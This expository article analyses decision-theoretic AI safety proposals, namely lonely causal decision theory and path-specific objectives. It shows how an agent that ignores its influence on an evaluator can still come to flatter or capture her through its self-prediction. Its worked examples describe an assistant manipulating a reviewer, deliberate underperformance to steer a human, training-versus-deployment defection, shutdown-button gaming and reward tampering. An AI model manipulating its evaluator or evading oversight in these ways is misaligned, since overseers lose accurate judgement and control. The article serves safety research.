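# Self-fulfilling manipulation in agents that treat their evaluator's state as given

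## What does it mean to treat an evaluator's state as given?

Self-fulfilling manipulation is a way in which an artificial agent can end up manipulating its evaluator, even though its designers built it to have no interest in influencing that evaluator. The evaluator is the person or system whose judgement determines how well each of the agent's acts scores. To remove the incentive to influence the evaluator, some AI safety researchers have proposed agents that compare their options as if nothing they did could change the evaluator's state. Such an agent still has to estimate that state, and it may base the estimate on a prediction of its own conduct. If it expects to manipulate the evaluator, it will expect the evaluator to have been manipulated already, and against such an evaluator manipulation can be the best choice. The tools for analysing these proposals come mostly from decision theory,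 the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims.

Suppose an assistant writes research summaries for a reviewer, who marks each one. The assistant can raise its mark by writing a better summary or by flattering the reviewer. It could compliment her judgement, reach conclusions she already likes, or use a tone that makes her less inclined to check the footnotes. An assistant whose only goal is a high mark will use whichever method works.

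Penalising flattery may be enough to prevent gross flattery, but to rule out manipulation more generally, the designer would have to write down which influences on a reviewer are improper. This is hard because a good summary is also meant to change the reviewer's mind. Shimi and Hubinger (2021) argue in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that a definition of deception precise enough to catch every trick would require nearly a full account of what people want from AI systems. They add that a definition might not help an overseer who is less capable than the system. For example, a program that paints can probably find an obscure picture to copy more easily than a human can establish that it copied. So they look for a broader property that rules out deception along with some harmless conduct. Ignoring one's own influence on other people is such a property. An assistant with this property gives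 itself no credit for changing the reviewer, but it also makes no effort to keep her as she was.

### Causal graphs and two decision theories

Both of the main proposals start from a causal graph. Each variable is a node, an arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. Researchers who study agents use a version called a causal influence diagram, in which some nodes are the agent's decisions, some are the utilities it tries to maximise, and the rest describe the world. In the assistant's graph, one arrow runs straight from the summary to the mark, because the reviewer marks what is on the page. Another path runs from the summary to the reviewer's state (her mood, her trust in the assistant, her willingness to check) and from there to the mark.

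*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) relies on an earlier theorem that a graph with a single decision allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. The reviewer's state lies on such a path. If someone deletes the arrow into her state from the graph the agent plans with, the incentive disappears.

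How an agent uses a graph depends on its decision theory. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by how good the news is that one has performed them. Fusco (2023) sets out the two kinds of expected utility side by side:

$$CEU(A)=\sum_S P_A(S)\,V(AS), \qquad EEU(A)=\sum_S P(S\mid A)\,V(AS).$$

Here $S$ ranges over the possible states of the world, and $V(AS)$ is the value of doing $A$ in state $S$. The formulas differ only in the probability. $P(S\mid A)$ is how likely $S$ is, given the information that the agent does $A$. $P_A(S)$ is how likely $S$ would be if the agent were to do $A$, so only causal dependence on the act counts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. In graph notation, $do(A)$ means setting a variable by hand rather than just observing it.

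The two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick first analyzed in a philosophical publication in 1969. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1,000 in a transparent box and either $1 million or nothing in an opaque one. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor put the million in only if it expected the player to take the opaque box alone. For an EDT agent, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so it takes one. A CDT agent reasons that the million is already either there or not. Whatever probability it gives to the million being there, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both.

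In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent correctly treats the predictor's decision as given, because nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes. But an assistant's actions do affect its reviewer's state. If flattering her would benefit the assistant, it will flatter her whether it follows CDT or EDT. The designer wants the assistant to treat the reviewer as CDT treats the predictor, as someone whose state may be correlated with the agent's choice but isn't caused by it. This is true of the predictor but deliberately false of the reviewer, or, on a more charitable reading, it specifies which effects the agent should care about.

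Newcomb's problem also shows how the trouble starts. An agent that knows how accurate the predictor is will naturally derive the probability $x$ from a guess about what it is about to do.

### Lonely causal decision theory

Shimi and Hubinger build the falsehood into the graph. Their rule is lonely CDT, or LCDT, and it works in four steps.

1. Take a causal graph of the situation and mark every node that stands for an agent's decision. The agent may be a person, another program, or the same agent at a later time.
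2. Follow each path that leads from the present decision to one of the marked nodes, and cut the last link on it. Earlier links stay. If the assistant emails the reviewer before she makes some choice, it still expects the email to arrive, but it no longer expects the email to affect what she chooses.
3. The marked node has now lost an input, so give it a substitute. Take a fixed prior $\pi$ over the agent's own act, and average the node's behaviour over that prior. For one human choice $h$ that follows one decision by the agent, this comes to $\tilde P(h)=\sum_{a'}\pi(a')\,P(h\mid do(a'))$.
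4. Choose as CDT would in the altered graph, that is, pick the act $a$ with the highest $\sum_h \tilde P(h)\,U(a,h)$.

The agent makes these cuts only when choosing an action. The rest of the time, it can keep and improve an accurate model in which its actions influence people.

One problem on which Shimi and Hubinger test the rule is Iterated Imitation, which lasts $n$ rounds. In each of the first $n-1$ rounds, the agent knows what a human is about to do and earns one point for doing the same. In the last round, a match is worth $2n$ points. The human picks at random in that round unless the agent has failed to match in every earlier round, in which case the human copies the agent, guaranteeing a match. With ten rounds, an agent that tries to match every time earns 9 points and then has an even chance of 20 more, for an expected total of 19. An agent that deliberately fails the first nine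 rounds earns nothing in them and then a certain 20. CDT and EDT agents both fail the early rounds on purpose to gain that one extra point in expectation.

An LCDT agent does not miss on purpose in the early rounds. Its early decisions affect the last human's choice only through links that it has cut, so it calculates that this human will behave the same way after a match as after a miss, whatever prior it uses. It therefore has no reason to give up the point for matching. After it matches, the human picks at random in the last round, and both of the agent's actions are equally good. The agent ends up with one point less than it could have had. This is the intended result, because only an agent willing to underperform in order to steer someone later could get the extra point.

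In another test problem, an agent cannot tell whether it is in training, under an overseer, or in deployment, where nobody watches. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run, while defecting in deployment earns 4. A calculating agent has reason to cooperate at least some of the time, in the hope of reaching deployment. The LCDT agent assumes that it cannot affect the overseer, so it considers only the deployment case and defects everywhere, including in training. Shimi and Hubinger count this as a success because they want an agent that does not hide its bad inclinations from the people who could still correct them. Whether the agent has good inclinations is a separate matter.

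The prior does not affect what the agent does in any of these problems. Shimi and Hubinger admit that it is unclear how to compute the prior, but are reassured that their problems never require it. They say it would matter if the agent could influence some later node by a path with no other agent on it, and some agent in its causal future also influenced that node. Marking a summary can easily meet both conditions, because the mark depends on what the assistant wrote and on the state of a reviewer whom the assistant has been able to influence.

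Whether it does meet them depends on how the designer draws the graph. If one node stands for the whole reviewer, including her marking, then every path from the summary to the mark passes through her. LCDT cuts all of these paths, so the assistant has no reason to prefer one summary to another. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge this limitation and note that an LCDT agent cannot even ask a human to open a door. To get useful work from the assistant, the designer has to represent the reviewer's state separately from how a reviewer in that state marks this particular summary. The assistant then takes the state as given but still has reason to prefer summaries that a reviewer in that state would mark highly.

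### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues base their proposal on that separation, but they apply it to parts of the world, whereas LCDT applies it to agents. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, as a person's political beliefs might be. They call the rest *robust*. In the assistant's case, the reviewer's state of mind is delicate and the accuracy of the summary is robust.

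The objective rests on an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the path-specific effect. To measure the ordinary effect of an act, one compares the outcome under that act with the outcome under some reference act. To measure its effect along certain paths only, one lets the new act make itself felt along those paths, while everything else goes on as though the agent had taken the reference act. Farquhar and colleagues keep the paths that avoid the delicate state. The designer names a default action $\bar a$ and works out $\mathbf Z_{\bar a}$, the values that the delicate state would take if the agent did $\bar a$. The agent then scores a candidate act $a$ by

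$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\,\mathbf Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon),$$

up to a constant that is the same for every act. $\mathcal U$ is the total utility, $\epsilon$ stands for the chance events, and $\pi$ (a different object from LCDT's prior) is the policy that the agent expects to follow at later steps. An ordinary agent would use the same expression with $\mathbf Z_a$, the delicate state that the act itself brings about. Replacing $\mathbf Z_a$ with $\mathbf Z_{\bar a}$ is the only change.

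If the assistant's default is a plain summary, a flattering summary gets the mark a reviewer would give it in the state the plain summary would have left her in. Compliments that work only by making the reviewer more lenient therefore don't raise the mark. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as giving the delicate state its "natural" distribution, the one it would have had under the default.

Removing the agent's incentive to change the delicate state does not stop it from changing that state by accident, so Farquhar and colleagues also require the state to be stable, meaning that unmotivated behaviour is unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. More important here, the agent still responds to the delicate state as it finds it. In one of their toy worlds, an agent with a path-specific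 objective will not push a person off a path into a river to clear a short cut, but it will take the short cut if the person is already in the water. Similarly, an assistant with this kind of objective has no incentive to make a reviewer more lenient, but it does have an incentive to exploit a reviewer it believes is already lenient.

For a single decision, the two proposals share a form. Let $z$ be the evaluator's state and $u(a,z)$ the score that act $a$ would get from an evaluator in that state. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over the agent's acts, which describes the conduct from which it infers the evaluator's state. The agent picks the act with the highest

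$$V(a)=\sum_z b(z)\,u(a,z), \qquad\text{where}\qquad b(z)=\sum_{a'}\mu(a')\,P(z\mid do(a')).$$

The estimate $b$ is the same for every act the agent compares. An agent that chooses this way is a *fixed-evaluator agent*, and the conduct that $\mu$ describes is its *baseline*. In LCDT, the baseline is the prior over the agent's own decision. In a path-specific objective, it is the default action $\bar a$, taken with probability 1.

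### Where the baseline comes from

Neither proposal specifies which baseline the designer should use. Koen Holtman, who has worked on related designs, raised this in a comment on the LCDT post. He wrote that the definition is ambiguous about how to construct the prior, and in particular whether the prior may take account of events before the decision. This gives the designer a lot of freedom, especially when agents make many decisions over time. Holtman did not think this was necessarily bad, since the designer could tune the prior to balance suppressing manipulation against effectiveness.

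His example was a football-playing agent that shoots better to the left. A reasonable prior has it shooting left most of the time, so the goalkeeper in its model leans left. With suitable numbers, its best shot is then to the right, contrary to its own prior. He suggested averaging over random shots instead. In the discussion that followed, he accepted the correction that a keeper who must move before the ball does is not reacting to the shot, so there is no link from shot to keeper to cut and the prior plays no role. The example needs a keeper who has learned from earlier shots. With that change, it is a fair warning that the choice of prior can decide what the agent does.

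A designer can set the baseline by hand. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen under a hypothetical policy that the designer trusts. Where that is impractical, they suggest using a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself, or freezing it at its present value. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a short post about the same problem, also separates the distribution over actions that the agent optimises from one that it leaves alone. As a reply to the post brought out, the resulting beliefs may be unrealistic. If the baseline is random action, and humans would not press the shutdown button of an agent that acted at random, the agent will be confident that nobody is going to press the button and will make no effort to check whether somebody has. However, the agent's expectations about itself do not affect the estimate, so they cannot lead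 it to manipulate, although a careless designer could still cause manipulation by writing it into the baseline.

The baseline can instead be the agent's accurate prediction of its own choice, its *self-prediction*. Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, took this course. They write $A$ for the agent's act, $B$ for the variable whose influence it should ignore, and $C$ for the outcome, and define

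$$v_d(d')=\mathbb E\,[U(C)], \quad A\sim d,\; A'\sim d',\; B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\; C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B)).$$

The distribution $d$ determines what the agent believes about $B$, and $d'$ is the behavior being evaluated. A distribution $d$ is optimal when no $d'$ does better under the beliefs that $d$ produces, so an agent that expects to follow $d$ has no reason to switch. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one optimal $d$ exists, though it may be a mixture of acts.

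Their example has a mixture as its only solution. An agent can shut down at once, press its own shutdown button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (after which humans press the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If the button stays unpressed, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips. If anyone presses it, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button itself, and 0 for the other two acts. An agent that expects to shut down at once expects the button to stay unpressed, so it would prefer to make ten paperclips. An agent that expects to make ten paperclips expects the button to be pressed, so it would prefer to shut down at once. The other two acts fail in the same way. The solution is an even chance of shutting down at once or making ten paperclips, each worth 5 in the agent's own calculation. In fact each yields 0, because the button is unpressed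 whenever the agent shuts down and pressed whenever it makes the paperclips.

In that example and in Holtman's, the agent's expectation undermines itself because expecting one act makes another look better. The definition also allows payoffs under which expecting an act makes that same act look better, so the self-prediction comes true because the agent believes it.

A self-prediction can also enter a path-specific objective whose default action the designer has fixed by hand. $\mathbf Z_{\bar a}$ describes what would happen if the agent took the default action now and followed $\pi$ afterwards. If the agent expects $\pi$ to include flattery next week, its prediction of the reviewer's state next week already includes the effects of that flattery. A designer can avoid this by estimating the delicate state with the hypothetical policy at every step, not just the current one.

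Finally, the agent can learn its baseline from its past conduct. A comment under *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes an agent that takes into account everything it has done and leaves out only the act it is now considering. Once it has done something that might get its shutdown button pressed, it starts to watch the button, which an agent with a hand-fixed baseline would fail to do. A reply raised the concern that such an agent might want to rewrite itself early on to lock in its current estimate before new evidence could change it. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that if the imputed state depends on the agent's current policy, the standard proofs that a learning algorithm will converge no longer apply. Even so, they count decoupled approval, a training method whose baseline is the agent's own policy, as a special case of their framework.

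An agent's behaviour still affects its estimate of the evaluator when the agent accurately predicts its own behaviour or draws on a record of its past conduct. Self-prediction has this effect within a single decision, and the record has it over many. For example, an assistant with a history of flattery infers that its reviewer has been softened and writes the summary that best suits such a reviewer. If that summary is also flattering, it becomes part of the history from which the assistant infers her state next time.

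## How can manipulation become self-fulfilling?

Suppose that the assistant has only two options. It can write an honest summary (H) or a flattering one (M, for manipulation). The reviewer will be in one of two states. She is *sound* if she judges as the designer intended, and *captured* if she judges under the assistant's improper influence. Flattery usually works, so after M she is captured with probability 0.9. After H the probability is 0.1, because a reviewer may go soft on an assistant that never tried to charm her. The mark depends on the summary and on her state:

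| | Sound evaluator | Captured evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Honest summary (H) | 4 | 6 |
| Flattering summary (M) | 1 | 8 |

These numbers are illustrations, not measurements. A sound reviewer recognizes flattery and marks it down, while a captured reviewer is more generous to everything, especially flattery.

An ordinary CDT agent takes into account that its choice changes the evaluator. It values M at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.3 and H at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2, so it flatters. An EDT agent gets the same values, because the only connection between act and state in this example is causal. Fixed-evaluator designs are meant to prevent this flattery.

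A fixed-evaluator agent uses one estimate of the reviewer's state for both acts. Let $p$ be its self-prediction, the probability it gives to its own choice of M. Its capture estimate $q$, the probability that the reviewer is captured, is then

$$q = 0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

With $q$ held fixed, the two acts are worth

$$V(M) = 1(1-q) + 8q = 1 + 7q, \qquad V(H) = 4(1-q) + 6q = 4 + 2q,$$

and the advantage of M over H is

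$$V(M) - V(H) = 5q - 3 = 4p - 2.5.$$

The advantage is zero at $p = 0.625$, where $q = 0.6$. The honest summary looks better to the agent below this threshold, and the flattering one looks better above it.

| Self-prediction $p$ | Capture estimate $q$ | Value of M | Value of H | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.2 | H |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 4.6 | H |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | H |
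| 0.625 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | tie |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 5.4 | M |
| 1 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 5.8 | M |

So cutting the link from the act to the reviewer's state changes what the assistant does only if its self-prediction starts below 0.625. If it starts above that, the fixed-evaluator agent also flatters the reviewer, but it does so because it believes she is probably captured already, whereas the CDT agent flatters her in order to capture her.

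Better self-knowledge does not solve this problem. An agent that is certain it will be honest finds honesty best, and one that is certain it will flatter finds flattery best. Each then acts as it predicted, so $p = 0$ is accurate for the honest agent and $p = 1$ for the flatterer. Philosophers call such choices ratifiable, meaning that each still looks best once the agent supposes that it has settled on it. Each agent also forecasts its own mark correctly, at 4.2 for the honest one and 7.3 for the flatterer, but misjudges the value of the act it does not take. The flatterer values an honest summary at 5.8, when a reviewer it had not flattered would give it 4.2 on average.

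*Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies an agent whose causal model may be mistaken, calls this kind of pairing a *steady state*. The agent's act is optimal given its beliefs, and what it observes after acting leaves those beliefs unchanged, so the same act remains optimal. Such an agent might escape by trying another act and learning from the result. The fixed-evaluator agent has less to learn, because its full model of the world may already contain the fact that flattery captures reviewers, and it sets that fact aside when it chooses.

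### No incentive, but still an effect

The formal guarantee behind these designs is correct, and the example does not contradict it. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives the definition and the path criterion that the guarantee rests on. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if giving that variable the value it would have had under a different decision would change the agent's expected utility. For the CDT assistant, a flattering summary is worth 7.3. It would be worth 1.7 if the reviewer were only as likely to be captured as after an honest summary. The difference of 5.6 is what capturing her is worth to that assistant. The fixed-evaluator assistant plans with a graph in which no path leads from the summary to her state, so its difference is zero.

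With $p = 1$, this assistant still leaves her captured nine times out of ten. Farquhar and colleagues require the delicate state to be stable because of side effects like this, and they describe proving stability as an open challenge. The example is a hard case for this requirement because the assistant looks for the summary that best suits a captured reviewer, and that summary is also the one that captures reviewers. A state that is stable under random disturbances may therefore still be changed by this assistant.

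### Where a high self-prediction could come from

Both predictions are accurate, so the outcome depends on where the agent starts. A record of past flattery, or what a model has read about systems like itself, could put $p$ above the threshold.

There is some evidence that such reading affects behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. More synthetic documents about misaligned AI produced notably more misaligned behaviour, and more documents about aligned AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects without removing them. Tice and colleagues call the harmful version self-fulfilling misalignment, but they propose a different mechanism from the one here, in which a model picks up a behavioural tendency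 from descriptions of AI and need not estimate an evaluator's state. In the running example, the expectation affects behaviour only through the payoffs, and with other payoffs the same expectation would do no harm. The two mechanisms could combine if training text supplied the initial $p$ and the payoffs determined how the model acted on it, but the experiment does not test this.

### The general condition

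The same reasoning works for any pair of acts and any two states. Write $q_M$ and $q_H$ for the probabilities of capture after M and after H, and define

$$g = u(M,\text{captured}) - u(H,\text{captured}), \qquad l = u(H,\text{sound}) - u(M,\text{sound}).$$

Here $g$ is what the agent gains by manipulating if the evaluator is captured, and $l$ is what it loses by manipulating if the evaluator is sound. In the example, $g = 8 - 6 = 2$ and $l = 4 - 1 = 3$. The advantage of M is

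$$gq - l(1-q) = (g+l)\,q - l,$$

so when $g$ and $l$ are both positive, M looks better exactly when $q$ exceeds $l/(g+l)$. As the self-prediction runs from 0 to 1, $q$ runs from $q_H$ to $q_M$. Both outcomes are therefore stable, in the sense that expecting either act makes that act look best, when

$$q_H < \frac{l}{g+l} < q_M.$$

In the example this is 0.1 < 0.6 < 0.9. The threshold for the self-prediction is

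$$p^* = \frac{l/(g+l) - q_H}{q_M - q_H} = \frac{0.6 - 0.1}{0.8} = 0.625.$$

With $l = 3$ and the same capture probabilities, the condition holds across a wide range, for every $g$ between one third and 27. The more reliably the act moves the evaluator, the further apart $q_H$ and $q_M$ are, and the wider this range becomes.

Outside the range, the assistant's self-prediction doesn't change its behavior. If flattery captured the reviewer only half the time, $q$ could never reach 0.6 and the assistant would always be honest. If the reviewer were captured with probability 0.65 even after an honest summary, $q$ could never fall to 0.6 and the assistant would always flatter. A baseline of perfect honesty wouldn't prevent this flattery, because the assistant would be responding to a reviewer who probably is captured.

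The same structure appears in decision theory, with a predictor in place of the evaluator. Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* describes a choice between boxes A and B. If the predictor expected the player to choose A, it put $10,000 in A. If it expected B, it put $1,000 in B and had already paid $1 million into the player's bank account. A player who expects to choose either box therefore has reason to choose that box. If the predictor is practically infallible, the condition above applies with $g = 1$, $l = 10$ and probabilities close to 0 and 1. A CDT player should then take B only if it is at least 10/11 (about 91%) sure that it will.

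In the box problem, the predictor makes the player's expectations matter, while in the assistant's case the designer does so by cutting the link. Before that change, CDT's recommendation in the running example did not depend on $p$, because flattery was worth 7.3 and honesty 4.2 whatever the assistant expected to do. Making the reviewer look like a predictor removes the incentive to capture her, but it also makes the recommendation depend on the agent's expectations about itself.

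### What the gain from manipulation measures

$g$ is the extra that a captured evaluator gives to the manipulative act over the honest one, not her overall generosity. Suppose that capture added 10 points to every mark, so that an honest summary scored 4 without capture and 14 with it, and a flattering one scored 1 and 11. Then $g$ would be −3. A CDT agent would flatter, since M would be worth 10 to it and H only 5. A fixed-evaluator agent would be honest whatever it expected, because the honest summary scores 3 points more in either state. The design therefore works as its proponents hope when capture makes the evaluator uniformly lenient.

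Capture causes trouble when it changes *what* she rewards. She may come to enjoy compliments and miss them when they are gone. She may also stop checking footnotes, and then an agreeable invention can outscore an accurate summary with awkward caveats. Recommender systems are another plausible case. *Agent Incentives* describes a redesigned recommender that gains nothing by changing its users' opinions but still has reason to deliver content it predicts they will click on. If it predicts that users will have extreme opinions, and such users prefer extreme content, then $g$ is the extra clicks that extreme content gets from them. Serving that content may be what keeps their opinions extreme.

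Tampering with the reward mechanism is a purer case. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if the delicate state is the physical implementation of the reward function, a modified version "might no longer punish the agent for having changed it". The penalty for tampering then belongs entirely to $l$, because only a sound evaluator imposes it. Without that penalty, $g$ is positive if tampering is even slightly convenient. A heavier penalty raises the threshold, but slowly. With $g = 2$ and $q_M = 0.9$, $l$ would have to exceed 18 to eliminate the manipulative outcome, so a sound reviewer would have to mark flattery below −14. No finite penalty would be enough if flattery captured her every time.

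### When the prior matters

The advantage of M can also be written as

$$(g+l)(q_M-q_H)(p-p^*),$$

which is 5 × 0.8 × (p − 0.625) in the example. The self-prediction affects the choice only through the first two factors, and they correspond closely to the two conditions that Shimi and Hubinger set in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* for the prior to matter (an agent-free path from the act to the outcome, and a later agent that also influences the outcome).

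If the summary affected the mark only through the reviewer's state, both summaries would score the same for any given state, so $g$ and $l$ would both be zero. If the summary did not affect the reviewer, $q_M$ would equal $q_H$. If it affected her but she did not affect the mark, each summary would score the same in both columns of the table, so $g$ would equal $-l$ and their sum would be zero. In all three cases, the comparison would not depend on $p$.

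Shimi and Hubinger's conditions, which they offer as necessary, are not sufficient. The uniformly lenient reviewer satisfies both, since the summary and her state each affect the mark, yet the prior does not influence the choice of summary. The prior matters only if the two effects interact, so that her state changes how much better one summary is than the other. For the prior to decide the choice, the threshold must also fall between the two capture probabilities.

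Shimi and Hubinger's own post contains one self-fulfilling case, although it involves no evaluator. An LCDT agent could take the first step of a long plan, such as starting a paperclip factory, because its prior is that its later self will probably carry on. The factory leads to paperclips by a path with no agent on it, and the later self affects how many paperclips there are, so the case meets both conditions. A commenter pointed out that an agent whose prior is that it will do nothing from now on has no reason to start the factory, while an agent that expects to go on choosing as it does now will start it and later proceed to the next step. Shimi and Hubinger remark that the plan needs a very specific prior, a strong belief that the agent will take the action that matters, and that characterising such priors would be a first step towards ruling such plans out. For an agent that predicts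 itself accurately, that belief may not be so unusual, because holding it helps to make it true. The commenter also noted that an agent that expects to do nothing next has little reason to begin thinking carefully, since that takes many steps too.

### Expectations that defeat themselves

Exchanging the payoffs of the two acts reverses the feedback. Let the flattering summary score 4 from a sound reviewer and 6 from a captured one, and let the honest summary score 1 and 8. This might describe a reviewer who is hard on plain summaries from an assistant she barely knows but values them highly once it has won her over. Flattery pays with a reviewer whom the assistant has yet to charm, and is wasted on one it has charmed. The capture probabilities stay as they were, and the advantage of M becomes

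$$(4+2q) - (1+7q) = 3 - 5q = 2.5 - 4p.$$

The agent now prefers to be honest if it expects to flatter, and to flatter if it expects to be honest, so it cannot consistently be certain of either act. The only equilibrium is a mixture with $p = 0.625$, at which both acts look equally good to the agent.

This is better than the certain manipulation a CDT agent would choose with these payoffs (5.8 against 1.7), but an assistant that flatters five times in eight is still unsafe. It also overestimates how well it will do. At the mixture it values each act at 5.2, but its flattering summaries earn 5.8 on average and its honest ones 1.7, for an overall average of about 4.3. The estimate is wrong because the reviewer's state depends on the act, while the assistant's calculation treats the two as independent.

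In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) use the term Decision Dependence for theories on which what a person ought to do, given her beliefs, sometimes depends on what she believes she will do. CDT is such a theory. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow says that CDT's advice changes as you make up your mind.

The standard self-frustrating case is Death in Damascus, due to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Death predicts people's movements very reliably, and tomorrow he will wait for a traveller in whichever city he expects them to be in. If the traveller expects to stay in Aleppo, Damascus looks safer, and if they expect to go to Damascus, Aleppo looks safer. *Tournament Decision Theory* includes an asymmetric version in which dying at home in Aleppo is less bad than dying in Damascus. Staying is worth 100 if Death is in Aleppo and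 1,100 if he is in Damascus. Going to Damascus is worth 1,000 if Death is in Aleppo and 0 if he is in Damascus. If the traveller believes with probability $x$ that they will stay, staying is worth $1100 - 1000x$ and going is worth $1000x$. These are equal at $x = 0.55$, which is the same kind of resting point as 0.625 in the reversed example.

A comment on the LCDT post describes a manipulation that can take this form. A person is about to press one of two buttons, and the agent can rewire them to swap what they do. LCDT cuts the link from the agent to the person's choice but not the link from the agent to the wiring, so the agent can predict which button the person will press and wire it to do what the agent wants. If the person has learned to expect the swap and presses the other button to compensate, the agent does better by leaving the wires alone.

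### The goalkeeper

Koen Holtman's football example, in which the agent shoots better to the left and the keeper in its model leans left, is one of these self-defeating cases. Suppose a shot to the left scores 50% of the time when the keeper also goes left and 90% when he goes right. A shot to the right scores 90% when he goes left and 30% when he goes right. Shooting left is then better when the keeper goes left less than 60% of the time. If the prior is 80% left and the keeper goes left equally often, a shot to the right scores 78% of the time and a shot to the left only 58%, so the agent shoots right, against its own prior.

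Holtman regarded this as a form of deception that LCDT was supposed to prevent. The reply was that the shot hides nothing and reveals what the agent wants. In the corrected example, the keeper remembers earlier shots, so each shot influences where he goes next time. LCDT replaces that influence with an average over the prior.

Most of the difficulty is not specific to LCDT. If the keeper goes left as often as the agent is disposed to shoot left, a plain CDT agent that estimates the keeper's movements from its own disposition faces the same calculation, even though it cuts no causal links. Its only stable policy is to shoot left 60% of the time.

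Another commenter objected that the agent would shoot left most of the time, because that is the Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. With the numbers above, both players choose left 60% of the time at equilibrium, and the agent scores with 66% of its shots. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a symmetrical game of this kind, where in the only pair of optimal policies, both agents choose between two actions with equal probability. If either agent favours one action even slightly, the other's best response is to play the opposite action every time.

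Holtman answered that he had in mind an agent that computes a single best act. To arrive at a mixture, an agent must be able to choose at random and must face an opponent who will notice and exploit a predictable pattern. LCDT removes that opponent's reactions from the agent's planning model. Holtman suggested a prior of random shots, under which the agent expects the keeper to go left half the time and shoots left every time. This removes the benefit of surprise but, as he recognised, a keeper who knows how the agent works can always go left. With these numbers, the agent then scores with only half its shots. Accurate self-prediction would restore the 60% mixture as an equilibrium. But at that point an agent that picks a single best act finds the two sides exactly equal, so its calculation gives it no reason to shoot left six times in ten.

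## Which choices are stable once the agent expects to make them?

When an agent makes a decision, it learns which act it has settled on. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a test of rational choice around that knowledge in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He called an option ratifiable if, supposing the agent will finally choose it, no other option looks better. Jeffrey summarized the advice as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen" (quoted in Sobel 1986, *Metatickles and Ratificationism*).

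### Jeffrey's test

Jeffrey's own theory was evidential. Newcomb's problem persuaded him that it could rank acts wrongly when an act is only a symptom of a state that the agent would like to influence but can't. Other philosophers responded by writing causal judgements into decision theory. Jeffrey hoped to manage without them, so he separated deciding on an act from performing it. Write $a^*$ for the decision to do $a$, and $\mathrm{Des}(a'\mid a^*)$ for the evidential value of performing $a'$ once the agent knows it has decided on $a$. Then $a$ is ratifiable when

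$$\mathrm{Des}(a\mid a^*)\;\ge\;\mathrm{Des}(a'\mid a^*)\quad\text{for every alternative } a'.$$

He applied the test to the prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners confess, each serves four years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does. But if he expects the other to do as he does, his own silence is evidence that the other will stay silent too, so evidential decision theory recommends silence. Now suppose he knows that he has decided to confess. The decision already indicates that the other will confess, and carrying it out adds no further evidence, so he would serve four years by confessing and ten by staying silent. If he has decided on silence instead, the other is probably silent too, and he would go free by confessing and serve a year by staying silent. Confessing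 is better after either decision, so it is the only ratifiable option.

This works only if the performance carries no evidence once the decision is known. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which anything that might make one prisoner slip between deciding and acting would make the other slip in the same way. Silence after a decision to confess is then a sign that the other prisoner has also stayed silent, and silence becomes the only ratifiable option. Jeffrey turned against the doctrine because of this variant while he was finishing the book. Sobel finds the variant far-fetched, since a change of mind doesn't count as a slip, and both prisoners are unlikely to have a stroke at once.

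Sobel preferred a case in which a filmgoer is nearly sure that the popcorn stall has sold out. The filmgoer also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal signal whenever there is popcorn, and that he will go to the stall only if the signal moves him to. He should stay in his seat. But if he supposes that he has decided to stay, and then imagines learning that he went anyway, the signal is the likely explanation, which means there is probably popcorn. Going therefore looks better even if he supposes he has decided to stay, so staying fails Jeffrey's test although it is the sensible choice.

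The test also gives the wrong result for the assistant in the running example, because the reviewer reacts to the summary and not to the intention behind it. If the assistant decided to flatter but submitted an honest summary, the probability of a captured reviewer would be 0.1. So whichever decision we suppose the assistant has made, M is worth 7.3 and H is worth 4.2, and only M is ratifiable. Jeffrey's version counts the assistant's influence on the reviewer, which the designer wanted the assistant to ignore.

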